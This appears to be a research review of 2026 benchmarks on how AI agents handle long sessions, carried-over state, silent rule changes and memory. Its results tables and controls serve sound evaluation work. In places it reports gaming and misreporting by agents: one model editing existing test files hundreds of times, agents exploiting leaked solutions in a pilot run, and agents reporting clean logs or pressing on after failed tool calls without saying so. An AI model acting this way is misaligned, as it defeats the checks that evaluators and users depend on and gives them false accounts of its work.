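| Model | GAIA2, search tasks | GAIA2, execution tasks | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro clearly did worse, and its result on execution tasks has a margin of plus or minus 7.5 points. But there was a loss of consistency that the averages don't show. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%.

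All three models also wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, well before the conversation had grown long. On SWE-Bench Pro the models inspected fewer files and started editing sooner. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this looks like sensible reuse of what they knew about the project, since their accuracy held. DeepSeek v4 Pro, however, made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

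Saved scripts also carried errors from one task to the next. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the script was reused in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, the success rate was 77.2% with scripts that had a fixed limit of this kind and 86.7% with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the task, so the scripts may not account for the whole difference. The rules hadn't changed here, and the limit was a flaw from the start. But when rules do change between stages, a saved script could keep applying an old rule after the agent has read the notice that replaced it.

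Keeping more of the conversation lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The harnesses normally allowed 200,000 tokens of context and summarized older material near that limit. Raising the limit to a million tokens kept almost the whole history available, but all three models did worse and ended up 4.3, 7.1 and 15.1 points below their results in fresh sessions. On GAIA2, a limit of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and lowered scores by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions. Memory systems offer options between keeping everything and keeping nothing, and EvoLink-Bench compares three such conditions.

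Knowledge carried over from earlier stages can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty setup left the correct solutions in a hidden part of the project's history. The agents found them during the early tasks and were solving every task by the third. The fault never showed up in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery.

Training can reduce the performance loss from a long session. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, lost 20.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro when its session persisted. After further training on separate phone-assistant tasks, the loss was 21.9 points. Training on the same tasks in runs of six, after a long prior session, cut the loss to 6.0 points. A control trained on single tasks after a long prior session lost 6.3 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from getting used to a long history.

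### Decisions that limit later ones

An earlier result can determine what an agent may validly do next, even if it changes no files. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) contains 97 tasks of this kind, based on Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes. For example, before a factory investigates why its parts vary in size, it must check its measuring gauge. If the gauge contributes more than 30% of the variation in the study, or can distinguish fewer than five categories of part, any analysis that relies on its measurements is unsound, however carefully the agent carries it out. The agent should then stop, gather better data or take another route.

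A generator produces the data, so an agent's earlier mistakes can't corrupt them. This also lets the testers create two versions of the same point in a workflow, one where the check succeeds and one where it fails. An agent that always carried on would be right every time the check succeeded and wrong every time it failed. The 13 models came fairly close to that, choosing correctly on average 92% of the time when the check succeeded and 19% of the time when it failed.

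Miscalculation explains little of this. Peng and colleagues examined 272 decisions in which the check failed and the agent had reported the correct diagnostic values. In 201 of them, the agent still took the wrong route, even though it had the result in its context.

Running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports judged that in 47% of them (interval 31% to 61%) the agent acted on invalid evidence at such points. The default instructions did not say that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, and saying so helped some models a good deal. The top-ranked model went from 23% to 79% correct when it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should. The other twelve models stayed below 50% on failed checks, so unclear instructions are probably only part of the problem.

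### Why a later stage may go worse

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) combines all these kinds of carryover. Its 32 everyday projects, contributed by people from diverse backgrounds, are set in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their own records, and environments for running code. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later subtasks depend on decisions the agent made earlier, values it calculated and files it produced. Programs and rubric-based graders assess the final state of the world and the files, using 195 criteria per project on average.

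The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness, and the best figure with a widely used harness was 38.5%. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project.

Chua also ran some of the subtasks in isolation under identical scoring criteria, and agents did substantially worse on them inside complete projects. The subtasks were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. An agent in the middle of a project has a long context and also has to work with its own earlier output, which may be flawed. The comparison measures the combined effect of the two without separating them.

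To separate them, a tester can run the same stage from four starting points. The success rates here are invented.

| Starting point for stage 5 | Environment | Context | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In isolation | Correct | Short handover note | 80% |
| Old history only | Correct | The agent's own history | 74% |
| Old environment only | As the agent left it | Short handover note | 60% |
| Full chain | As the agent left it | The agent's own history | 50% |

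Suppose the agents solve stage 1 in 90% of runs and stage 5 of the full chain in 50%. Ten points of that 40-point drop occur because stage 5 is harder than stage 1, even when run in isolation. The history alone lowers the success rate by 6 points, and the damaged environment alone lowers it by 20. The remaining 4 points are lost only when the agent has both.

Without a correct handover note, an agent with a new context would fail for lack of information. If an agent keeps its history but gets a corrected environment, evaluators have to tell it about the correction, as Froger and colleagues did, or it will look for files that no longer exist. A history full of mistakes may do harm through its content or its length, and evaluators can find out which by replacing it with unrelated text of equal length.

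Existing experiments cover parts of this scheme. Froger and colleagues' coding tasks come close to testing the history alone, because the project's code was correct at the start of every task and only the conversation and home folder carried over. DeepSeek v4 Pro still lost 6.1 points, so an agent can do worse without inheriting broken code. The experiment also compared each task with a fresh run of the same task, which rules out harder tasks as the cause.

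*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) examines damaged environments. Ten coding agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but 51% when the requests came in chains of 20. The drop came from mistakes the agents missed. After such a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later. When Gupta asked them whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Poor code in general did not explain the drop, because agent-written code that had passed a check was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

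Telling the agent that a request had failed and giving it one chance to repair the mistake raised completion in chains from 51% to 59%. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed the requests that followed, which is good evidence that the damage itself had been causing failures. But a fault in the preceding request can't explain all the failures. If 49% of chained requests fail, and a request is twice as likely to fail after a failure as after a success, then about a quarter or more of the requests that follow a success must fail, compared with only 5% of requests in isolation. Older, unnoticed mistakes could explain this difference, as could the longer history.

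A tester can also correct the agent's information instead of its files. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had agents take over software projects and work out from the past conversation which requirements still applied. The agents delivered everything asked for in 4.95% of cases, and in only 8.11% when Chen gave them the correct requirements. Recovering the requirements was hard for the agents, but most of the difficulty lay in the work itself, as we would expect if the stage were simply harder.

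Dividing a task into steps seems to do little harm by itself. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) reports a pilot with 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which solving a task in several steps roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the success rate.

Without these controls, comparing long runs with short ones is misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a long history is often a result of errors as well as a possible cause of them.

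Scoring is also harder when a chain ends at the first failure. If unreached stages count as failures, as they do in the main score of Song and colleagues, the success rate falls along the chain even where the agent could have completed the later stages. If unreached stages are excluded, the later success rates cover only runs that had gone well up to that point, so performance may seem to improve. Starting some runs partway through avoids both problems. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does something similar by giving a model another agent's unfinished work and judging the model relative to the progress already made.

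When the rules also change between stages, that change is another possible cause of a drop in performance. To isolate its effect, the tester needs a matched control that starts from the same carried-over state but keeps the old rules.

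## Measuring adaptation after a rule change

An agent whose usual method stops working has to notice a change, identify what changed, revise its strategy, and finish the task with the new strategy. In the depot, an unannounced price swap would first show up as lower earnings than expected. The agent would then have to work out that the prices had swapped rather than, say, that some units had gone missing on the way, start shipping by South, and still hold back enough units for stage 3. Announcing the change removes the first step and most of the second.

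An agent can manage one of these steps and fail the next. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a detector at first responds only to two objects together, and later to a single object. An agent may notice at once that its old pair behaves oddly but still be far from finding the new rule, because it has to work out again which objects matter and how they combine. An agent can also revise its strategy without identifying the new rule. For example, if it has three tools to choose from, it can try each one until something works.

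A score after the change depends on all four steps and on everything else that makes a task hard. In Ye's test, a small model called gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed only 39% of its turns after one hidden change, while copies of the same runs that continued without the change completed 80%. The change therefore accounts for 41 of the 61 points the agent lost, and it would have lost the other 20 anyway. Comparing the agent with its own earlier score doesn't isolate the effect of the change either, because later turns also have a longer history and different requests.

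### Tools that silently stop working

In the main version of Ye's set-shifting test, the user asks on every turn for a meeting time and a draft email proposing it. The agent has fifteen tools for finding a free slot, divided into three groups of five. All fifteen take the same inputs and have neutral descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the other two return a failure with no explanation. The agent gets no notice when the working group changes.

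A full run lasts 90 turns:

- **Turns 1 to 15.** Group A works.
- **Turns 16 to 40.** Group B works.
- **Turns 41 to 65.** The run splits into three copies. In one, A works again (a *reversal*). In another, C works for the first time (a *novel shift*). In the last, B keeps working (the *no-shift control*).
- **Turns 66 to 90.** The reversal copy and the novel-shift copy each split into three again, with A, B or C working.

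Ye saves the whole session before each split and resumes it in every copy, so the copies start from the same conversation and habits. Any difference between them after turn 40 comes from the tools or chance. Each model went through the schedule 16 times.

The *target share* s is the fraction of an agent's slot-lookup calls that go to the working group during the stretch after a possible shift. Ye multiplies the shares from successive stretches to get *set-shifting accuracy*:

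Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

An agent with a share of 0.5 after the first shift and 0.8 after the second has a Φ of 0.4. Both the share and Φ count extra calls as errors. An agent that calls one tool from each group on every turn always calls the working one, but its share is 1/3 and its Φ after two stretches is 1/9. Ye therefore also records completion, the percentage of turns in which the agent called at least one working tool, used the necessary supporting tools and took no forbidden action. The table compares the three copies over turns 41 to 65.

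| Model | Completion, no shift (%) | Completion, reversal to A (%) | Completion, shift to C (%) | Target share, no shift | Target share, shift to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94 | 75 | 66 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80 | 74 | 39 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| gpt-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models had little difficulty going back to a group that had worked before. All four had more difficulty finding the untried group. The group they were leaving mattered much less. Agents shifting to B had almost the same target share whether they came from A or C.

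The models rank differently on target share and completion. After the shift to C, deepseek-v4-pro had a higher target share than gpt-5.5 but completed far fewer turns. It tended to commit to one group, which worked very well in some runs and not at all in others. gpt-5.5 rarely committed, calling all three groups on 51% of turns and missing the working one on only 13%. Someone who pays for every call, or whose tools have side effects, may prefer deepseek-v4-pro's pattern, but for most users a redundant lookup is surely better than a missing one. Mixing groups also has limits. When C became the working group only at turn 66, after a return to A, gpt-5.5's completion fell to 69%, compared with 100% in the matching control.

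Ye also checked whether agents that missed C were perseverating, since trouble forming a habit would look like the same error. A run counted as settled on B if at least 80% of its lookup calls went there in turns 36 to 40. deepseek-v4-pro had settled in 12 of 16 runs and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 10. When the agents in those runs later missed C, they went back to B in 100% and 93% of cases respectively, as perseveration would predict. mimo-v2.5 had settled in only two runs, so Ye attributes its failures to trouble forming a habit rather than to perseveration.

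An *adaptive prompt* substantially raised the average Φ of the stronger models. It told the agent to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to switch groups as soon as one failed, and to avoid mixing groups. With this prompt, gpt-5.5's average went up from 0.14 to 0.86, and deepseek-v4-pro's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74. The average rose only slightly for mimo-v2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and gemini-3.5-flash-lite (0.25 to 0.32). In one deepseek-v4-pro run with the prompt, the agent tried B, A and C in quick succession on turn 41 and used only C from then on.

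Much of gpt-5.5's gain comes from dropping redundant calls, since the prompt describes almost exactly the behaviour that Φ rewards and gpt-5.5 was already completing most turns. But its misses on the novel group also fell, from 18% of turns to none, and deepseek-v4-pro's fell from 36% to none. Both agents could evidently switch, though they often didn't under the ordinary prompt.

How many groups an agent calls also depends on how the tools are described. In two other settings, Ye presented the same groups either as rival providers of one service or as complementary sources of information. The rival version led to narrower choices in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In a cloud-storage setting, gpt-5.5 averaged five groups per turn with the complementary version and about one with the rival version. An agent that calls every group may therefore be interpreting the tool descriptions reasonably.

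### Breaking an assumption the agent relies on

Ye chose the change in advance, but Singh and colleagues first look at how agents succeed and then break something that their success depended on. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), works on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands.

The pipeline has GPT-5.5 attempt each task eight times and discards the task if every attempt fails. A second GPT-5.5 process reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they made that the instructions don't guarantee, such as that a directory is writable or that a tool behaves in the standard way. The pipeline then proposes a change that makes one assumption false and builds the altered environment, keeping the instructions and success criterion the same. The changed task must pass the checks on the old and new reference solutions described earlier, and GPT-5.5 must solve it at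 least once in eight new attempts. A further review rejects changes that agents can get around without adapting or by cheating the tests.

One task is to start a server in the background, train a small model and register it. The original runs started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. AGNI put a script in front of `nohup` that refuses to launch the server, but an agent can still start the server directly. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped `nohup`, checked that the server responded and passed every test. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used `nohup` and failed every test.

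The pairs of original and changed tasks are matched controls, though of a different kind from Ye's. The agent starts every changed task afresh, without having succeeded in the unchanged environment, so the "old rule" is an expectation from training rather than something it learned in an earlier stage. AGNI therefore measures how agents recover from a false assumption, which may be easier or harder than giving up a habit formed during the run.

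Singh and colleagues measure the success rate in three conditions: the original task (P_base), the changed task (P_novel), and the changed task with a notice that states exactly what changed but not what to do about it (P_disc). From these they calculate:

- **adaptation gap** = P_base − P_novel;
- **disclosure gain** = P_disc − P_novel;
- **recovery fraction** = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap.

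On the ET-eval task set, seven models averaged 84.1% success on the original tasks and 53.4% on the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 30.7 points. The recovery fraction averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. An agent at exactly these averages would gain 0.717 × 30.7, or about 22 points, from the notice, raising its success rate on the changed tasks to about 75%. The remaining gap of about 9 points would come from difficulty handling the change even after the notice.

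| Model | Original tasks, ET-eval (%) | Changed tasks, ET-eval (%) | Gap, ET-eval | Gap, TB-Lite | Gap, TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
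| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |

A model's score on the original ET-eval tasks doesn't reliably predict its score on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones.

The gap is hard to interpret without the model's starting success rate. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral-Large-3 started from 21.1% and lost about two thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 started from 73.8% and lost about a sixth. The gaps also depend on which changes the pipeline kept, since it discarded any that left the reference solution working. They are therefore better evidence of how models differ than of how often ordinary software updates will make an agent fail. The changes were still relevant to models other than GPT-5.5, whose assumptions inspired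 them, since agents touched the changed component in more than 90% of runs on every task set.

To see where agents failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the runs on changed ET-eval tasks. An agent *recognized* a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected. It *diagnosed* the change if it identified the cause well enough to act on it, and it *revised* its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a new method.

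| Runs that reached each step (%) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Completed the task | 74.5 | 35.5 |

The two models recognized changes equally often. Grok-4.20 lost 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, 8 between diagnosis and revision, and 12 between revision and completion. The 12-point loss may have little to do with adaptation, since the model also failed 28% of the original tasks. GPT-5.5 lost very little after recognition. Most of its failures came in runs where it never treated anything as unexpected.

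Some rule changes are easy to miss because they produce no error message. One such change altered the encoding of a set of log files so that ordinary text searches found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 initially treated the lack of matches as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and then reported that the logs contained no errors or warnings. In another task, it built an application and confirmed that its file existed but never launched it, so the failure appeared only when the tests ran.

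Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 64% of the runs where it revised its strategy after diagnosing the change, but in only 20% of those where it revised without a diagnosis. Diagnosis probably helps, though some of this difference may arise because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to work around.

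The comparison between these two models needs some care because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning turned off. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini from 41.5% to 61.9% on changed tasks, although Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own runs as well as the other models' runs, and it could see which runs had passed.

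Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training made agents more capable but widened the adaptation gap.

| Qwen3-8B on ET-eval | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Trained on tasks paired with changed versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
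| The same, labelling the purpose of each command | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Judged by the gap alone, ordinary training made adaptation worse, even though it raised success on changed tasks. Including changed tasks in training helped much more, as did requiring the agent to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The benefit may be partly specific to the kind of change that AGNI makes, since the same pipeline built the training and test changes. On changed TB-Lite tasks, success was 2.7% with ordinary training and only 5.0% with training on paired versions.

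Rewarding signs of adaptation was less useful. One scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after a failure that it had labelled with a diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. Counting diagnoses or revisions is therefore a poor way to measure adaptation unless the test also checks that they help the agent succeed.

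### A hidden rule that drifts

In the terminal tasks, a changed environment often produces an error message that points towards the cause. In AdaExploreBench, the only clue for an agent that doesn't investigate is that its choices start to earn less. Partway through a series of cases, the hidden rule replaces one relevant detail and reverses the effect of another, which Wang and colleagues call *rule drift*.

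Each of the 256 episodes contains 12 batches of eight cases, and the rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7. Each case lists eight details, three of which matter. Before a batch, the agent may choose to *probe* by making up as many as 16 cases of its own and seeing what each of the four actions would earn.

The default setting also *masks history*. After each batch, the test software removes the completed cases and the agent's choices from the agent's context, but leaves the scores and probe results. The agent can still tell that its scores are falling, but it has to rely on the probes it chose to run to find out why.

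*Calibrated accuracy* is the score used earlier, which runs from 0 (random) to 100 (perfect) and gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions. *Change recognition*, also scored from 0 to 100, is based on asking the agent, before the change and again at the end, which details matter and in which direction. The agent loses credit for missing a real change and for reporting a false one. The last two columns show how many points of calibrated accuracy each model gained when Wang and colleagues removed the drift, and when they kept the drift but stopped masking completed cases.

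| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Gain without drift | Gain with cases kept visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | +0.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | +14.7 | +17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | +12.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | +6.1 | +16.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | +2.2 | +15.9 |
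| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | +0.1 | +15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | +0.6 | +5.7 |

Across all seven models tested, removing the drift raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points, and keeping completed cases visible raised it by an average of 10.3 points. The 6.2-point gain given earlier for removing the drift covers only six of these models. For the same six, keeping completed cases visible raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points.

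A tester who only compared GPT-6-Sol's accuracy before and after the rule change would have blamed the whole decline on the change, which is why a no-change control is also needed. GPT-6-Sol was one of six models whose accuracy fell sharply in the first batch after the change, by 26.9 points on average. In the last two batches, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Yet GPT-6-Sol did hardly any better over whole episodes without a rule change. The two settings look the same to the agent until the change, so its accuracy probably also fell later in the control episodes. It probed much less in the control (57 cases on average, against 99), which may be part of the reason.

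Wang and colleagues conclude from the gains with visible cases that agents use evidence well but are poor at collecting it. That seems right for accuracy, but change recognition barely improved in this setting. It moved by little more than three points in either direction for six of the seven models, and fell from 25.9 to 13.9 for Qwen3.8-27B. The extra cases helped most agents choose better actions without helping them identify what had changed. They may have harmed Qwen3.8-27B, which cut its probing by more than half and almost never rechecked an earlier probe, so it may have kept relying on evidence from before the drift.

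More probing didn't improve accuracy either. When Wang and colleagues made probing compulsory, agents probed much more, but their average accuracy fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that agents often choose uninformative probes, although the test doesn't directly measure probe quality.

Many agents also had an incomplete idea of the first rule. Before the rule changed, agents named exactly the right three details in only 23.8% of assessments, and an agent that never learned a detail can't report that it no longer matters. In 36.3% of episodes, agents gave the same description of the rule before and after the change. They recognized 33.5% of the changes to which details mattered but only 10.8% of the reversals. Reversals are harder to score on because the agent has to get the direction right both before and after the change.

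In one factory-scheduling episode, GPT-6-Sol had evidence of a reversal but didn't use it. The trend in a production line's output had previously favoured weaker intervention, but after the drift it favoured stronger intervention. The agent then ran two probes that differed only in this trend. The best action was the same in both, but the payoffs showed the new direction. At the end of the episode, the agent correctly named the new detail that had replaced an old one, but still gave the old direction for the trend.

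Agents can hold on to early ideas even when no rule has changed. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working out hidden rules that stayed the same throughout, such as the effects of symbols on a grid or the inheritance of traits in an invented species. It reports that agents fixed on an early pattern or assumption and kept exploring within it, which it calls *in-context locking*. It also reports that the entropy of one model's output, GLM-4.5, fell during most of each run. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so the output became more predictable. That would also happen if an agent had correctly worked out the rules, so the stronger evidence is the researchers' own reading of the runs. All five models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the finding suggests that some apparent failures to adapt to a rule change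 are general failures to revise early beliefs. A control with no rule change helps distinguish the two.

### Where adaptation fails

Agents struggle with different steps in these experiments, largely because each experiment makes a different step difficult. In Ye's test, the agent sees immediately that a call has failed, and it doesn't need to know why because there are only two other groups to try. Agents that miss the working group mostly do so because they don't try something new. In AGNI, an error may have dozens of possible causes, and the weaker models tend to get stuck on diagnosis. The strongest model has the most trouble with an earlier step, treating something as unexpected. In AdaExploreBench, the agent has to design its own experiments, often before it has properly learned the first rule, so the quality of its evidence limits how well it can do the later steps.

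The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that agents fail at diagnosis or at exploration. The studies also tested mostly different models. GPT-5.5 is the only model in both Ye's main results and AGNI's, and AdaExploreBench shares no models with either.

The forms of help also differ. Ye's adaptive prompt provides a strategy, AGNI's notice provides specific information about what has changed, and the visible cases in AdaExploreBench provide data. AGNI's notice helps with both noticing and identifying the change, so a high recovery fraction doesn't show which was the obstacle. A tester could separate them by adding a vaguer notice that says only that something has changed. If the vaguer notice recovered most of the gap, the agents' main problem would be noticing the change, and if only the full notice helped, it would be identifying it. Giving the same agents a strategy as well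 would show how much of the remaining difficulty lies in revision.

### When it is reasonable not to switch

An agent that keeps using its old method may lack good evidence that the method has stopped working. Tools sometimes fail briefly and then recover, and an agent that abandoned a tool after every error would waste a lot of effort.

Suppose a working tool fails 10% of the time, a broken one fails 90% of the time, and the agent initially assigns a 2% chance to the tool being broken. By Bayes' rule, one failure raises that chance to about 16%, two raise it to 62%, and three to 94%. It is therefore reasonable for the agent to retry the tool after one failure, but not to ignore ten failures in a row. Whether to try another tool also depends on how much effort that takes, and a single quick call may be worth making at 16%.

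Some of Ye's runs support the objection. On turn 41, all eight of mimo-v2.5's calls to tools in groups A and B failed. It was unclear from the failure message whether the tool was broken or the calendar was full. The agent concluded that there were no free morning slots and drafted an email asking for another day. This conclusion was wrong but consistent with the message, though the agent could have tested it by calling any tool from group C.

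Ye tested the objection by having failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable. The clearer message made little difference to set-shifting accuracy. For gpt-5.5, Φ was 0.06 with the bare message and 0.05 with the clearer one. For deepseek-v4-pro, it averaged 0.34 and 0.36, and two of the four runs stayed close to zero in both conditions. This is limited evidence against the objection. At most five runs per model received the clearer message, and the test didn't include mimo-v2.5, which had misread the bare message. An agent told that a tool is temporarily unavailable also has a reason to try it again later. For gpt-5.5, a low Φ mostly reflects extra calls rather than a failure to find the working group.

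The length of the failures is more persuasive evidence of a failure to adapt. In one deepseek-v4-pro run, the agent settled on group A at the start and kept using it after the working group changed to B and then to C. On turn 41 it noted in its reasoning that all the lookups had failed, then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and wrote the email. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. Temporary faults could not plausibly be common enough to justify continuing for that long. The agent may have believed that its workaround was good enough, since only the tools gave it feedback and nobody told it that the turn had failed. A test could rule out this explanation by having the user complain.

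Testers can also account for the strength of the agent's evidence when they score its responses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a card-sorting task in which some cards fit more than one rule, so matching them correctly doesn't reveal which rule is in force. The designers control where these ambiguous cards appear. They count a response as perseverative only if the agent returns to a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last change, so an agent that hasn't yet seen decisive evidence isn't penalized.

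A tester can also compare the agent with an ideal player. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), participants fill nets with animals, and sudden jumps in what is on offer often make it better to abandon a partly filled net. An optimal player scores 0 for persistence, and a negative score means switching too early. People tend to persist too long at this task, and GPT-5 persisted even longer. Comparison with an ideal player distinguishes justified persistence from excessive persistence, but a tester can calculate the ideal baseline only when the task is simple enough to solve exactly.

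An agent's own choices sometimes leave it with weak evidence of a rule change. A depot agent that ships only by North will never learn that the price for South has risen. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) notes that passive watching can fail completely, because an agent's current actions may produce the same observations under the old rule and the new one. The agent then has to act differently to detect the change. If it can probe with little expense or risk, as in AdaExploreBench, it is fair to count a failure to look for evidence as part of a failure to adapt. This is much less fair when every experiment costs money or risks damage, and the score should then take that expense or risk into account.

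The opposite error, switching unnecessarily, also needs a test. Ye's adaptive prompt instructs the agent to switch after any failure, which is ideal when a failed call always means that the whole group has stopped working. If tools also failed at random, an agent following this policy would keep abandoning good ones. Ye suggests making reliability random in future versions. Adding occasional random failures to the no-shift control would show how often an agent switches unnecessarily.

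## Separating memory from other abilities

An agent may break a new rule in a late stage because it lost the rule, and better storage would help only in that case. It may instead have saved the rule and never looked it up, or looked it up without realising that a later notice had amended it. It may also have had every relevant event in its context and failed to work out what they implied together.

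| What the agent has to do | How it could fail in the depot | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Store a fact | A summary of stage 1 drops the notice about the better route | Clear the notes, and see whether the score falls |
| Retrieve it | The notice is in a file that the agent never opens in stage 3 | Put perfect notes in front of the agent |
| Know whether it still holds | A later notice reverses the first, and the agent follows the first | Freeze the notes, and compare with a run that may revise them |
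| Compute the present state | The agent has seen every delivery and shipment but gets its stock wrong | Ask how many units are left |

If clearing the notes makes no difference, either the agent wasn't using them or it could find the same information elsewhere. If freezing the notes makes no difference after an amendment, the agent's revisions weren't helping. Asking the agent directly how many units the depot holds tests whether it can work out the number, separately from whether it acts on it. In the reference plan, 6 units arrive, 4 leave, 4 arrive and 2 leave, so the depot holds 4 at the start of stage 3, though no message gives that figure. If an agent answers "4" and then tries to ship 6, the problem is something other than its memory.

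Perfect notes can be a complete list of deliveries and shipments, from which the agent must calculate the current stock, or they can include the current stock itself. Only the second kind rules out arithmetic mistakes. With either kind, failures that persist have a cause other than faulty notes. In *Take It From Here*, for example, agents rarely delivered everything even when they had the correct requirements.

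### Whether the task needs memory

A test is a poor measure of memory if an agent without memory would score just as well. To check for this, *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each task with and without a memory system, using the same language model both times. It calls the difference in score the *memory gain*.

On three existing tests, the runs without memory keep the transcript unchanged, while the memory system replaces older material with a summary once the transcript passes 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. On coding tasks, summaries made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate and lowered those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B by 1.0 and 3.2 points. A coding agent can usually reopen a file to recover what the summary left out, but in customer-service dialogues a customer's request may exist only in the conversation. Summaries raised Haiku 4.5's success rate on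 those dialogues from 50.0% to 58.7%. On difficult web tasks, a more structured summary raised its success rate from 34.3% to 38.6%.

A good part of the larger gain on the dialogues may come from differences between runs. When Xu, Wang and colleagues tried structured summaries on the dialogues, Haiku 4.5 scored 57.6% without memory and 60.1% with it. Its no-memory scores in the two runs differ by 7.6 points, almost as much as the larger gain.

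They also built a research test in which the agent has to combine facts from several documents. In the first version, frontier models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 (out of 1) without any memory, because the answers were in their training data. The final version replaces names, numbers and dates with invented ones. The table compares A-Mem, a system that links and revises its notes, with a simple keyword search.

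| Facts to combine | No memory | A-Mem | Gain from A-Mem | Keyword search | Gain from keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.709 | 0.379 | 0.808 | 0.478 |
| 4 | 0.290 | 0.540 | 0.250 | 0.555 | 0.265 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.009 | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.425 | 0.416 |

A-Mem's score falls as the questions get longer, but A-Mem raises the score most on the longest ones, which are nearly impossible without memory. Even this gain doesn't measure memory alone because, as Xu, Wang and colleagues point out, a memory system also changes what the agent does next, and so what it sees.

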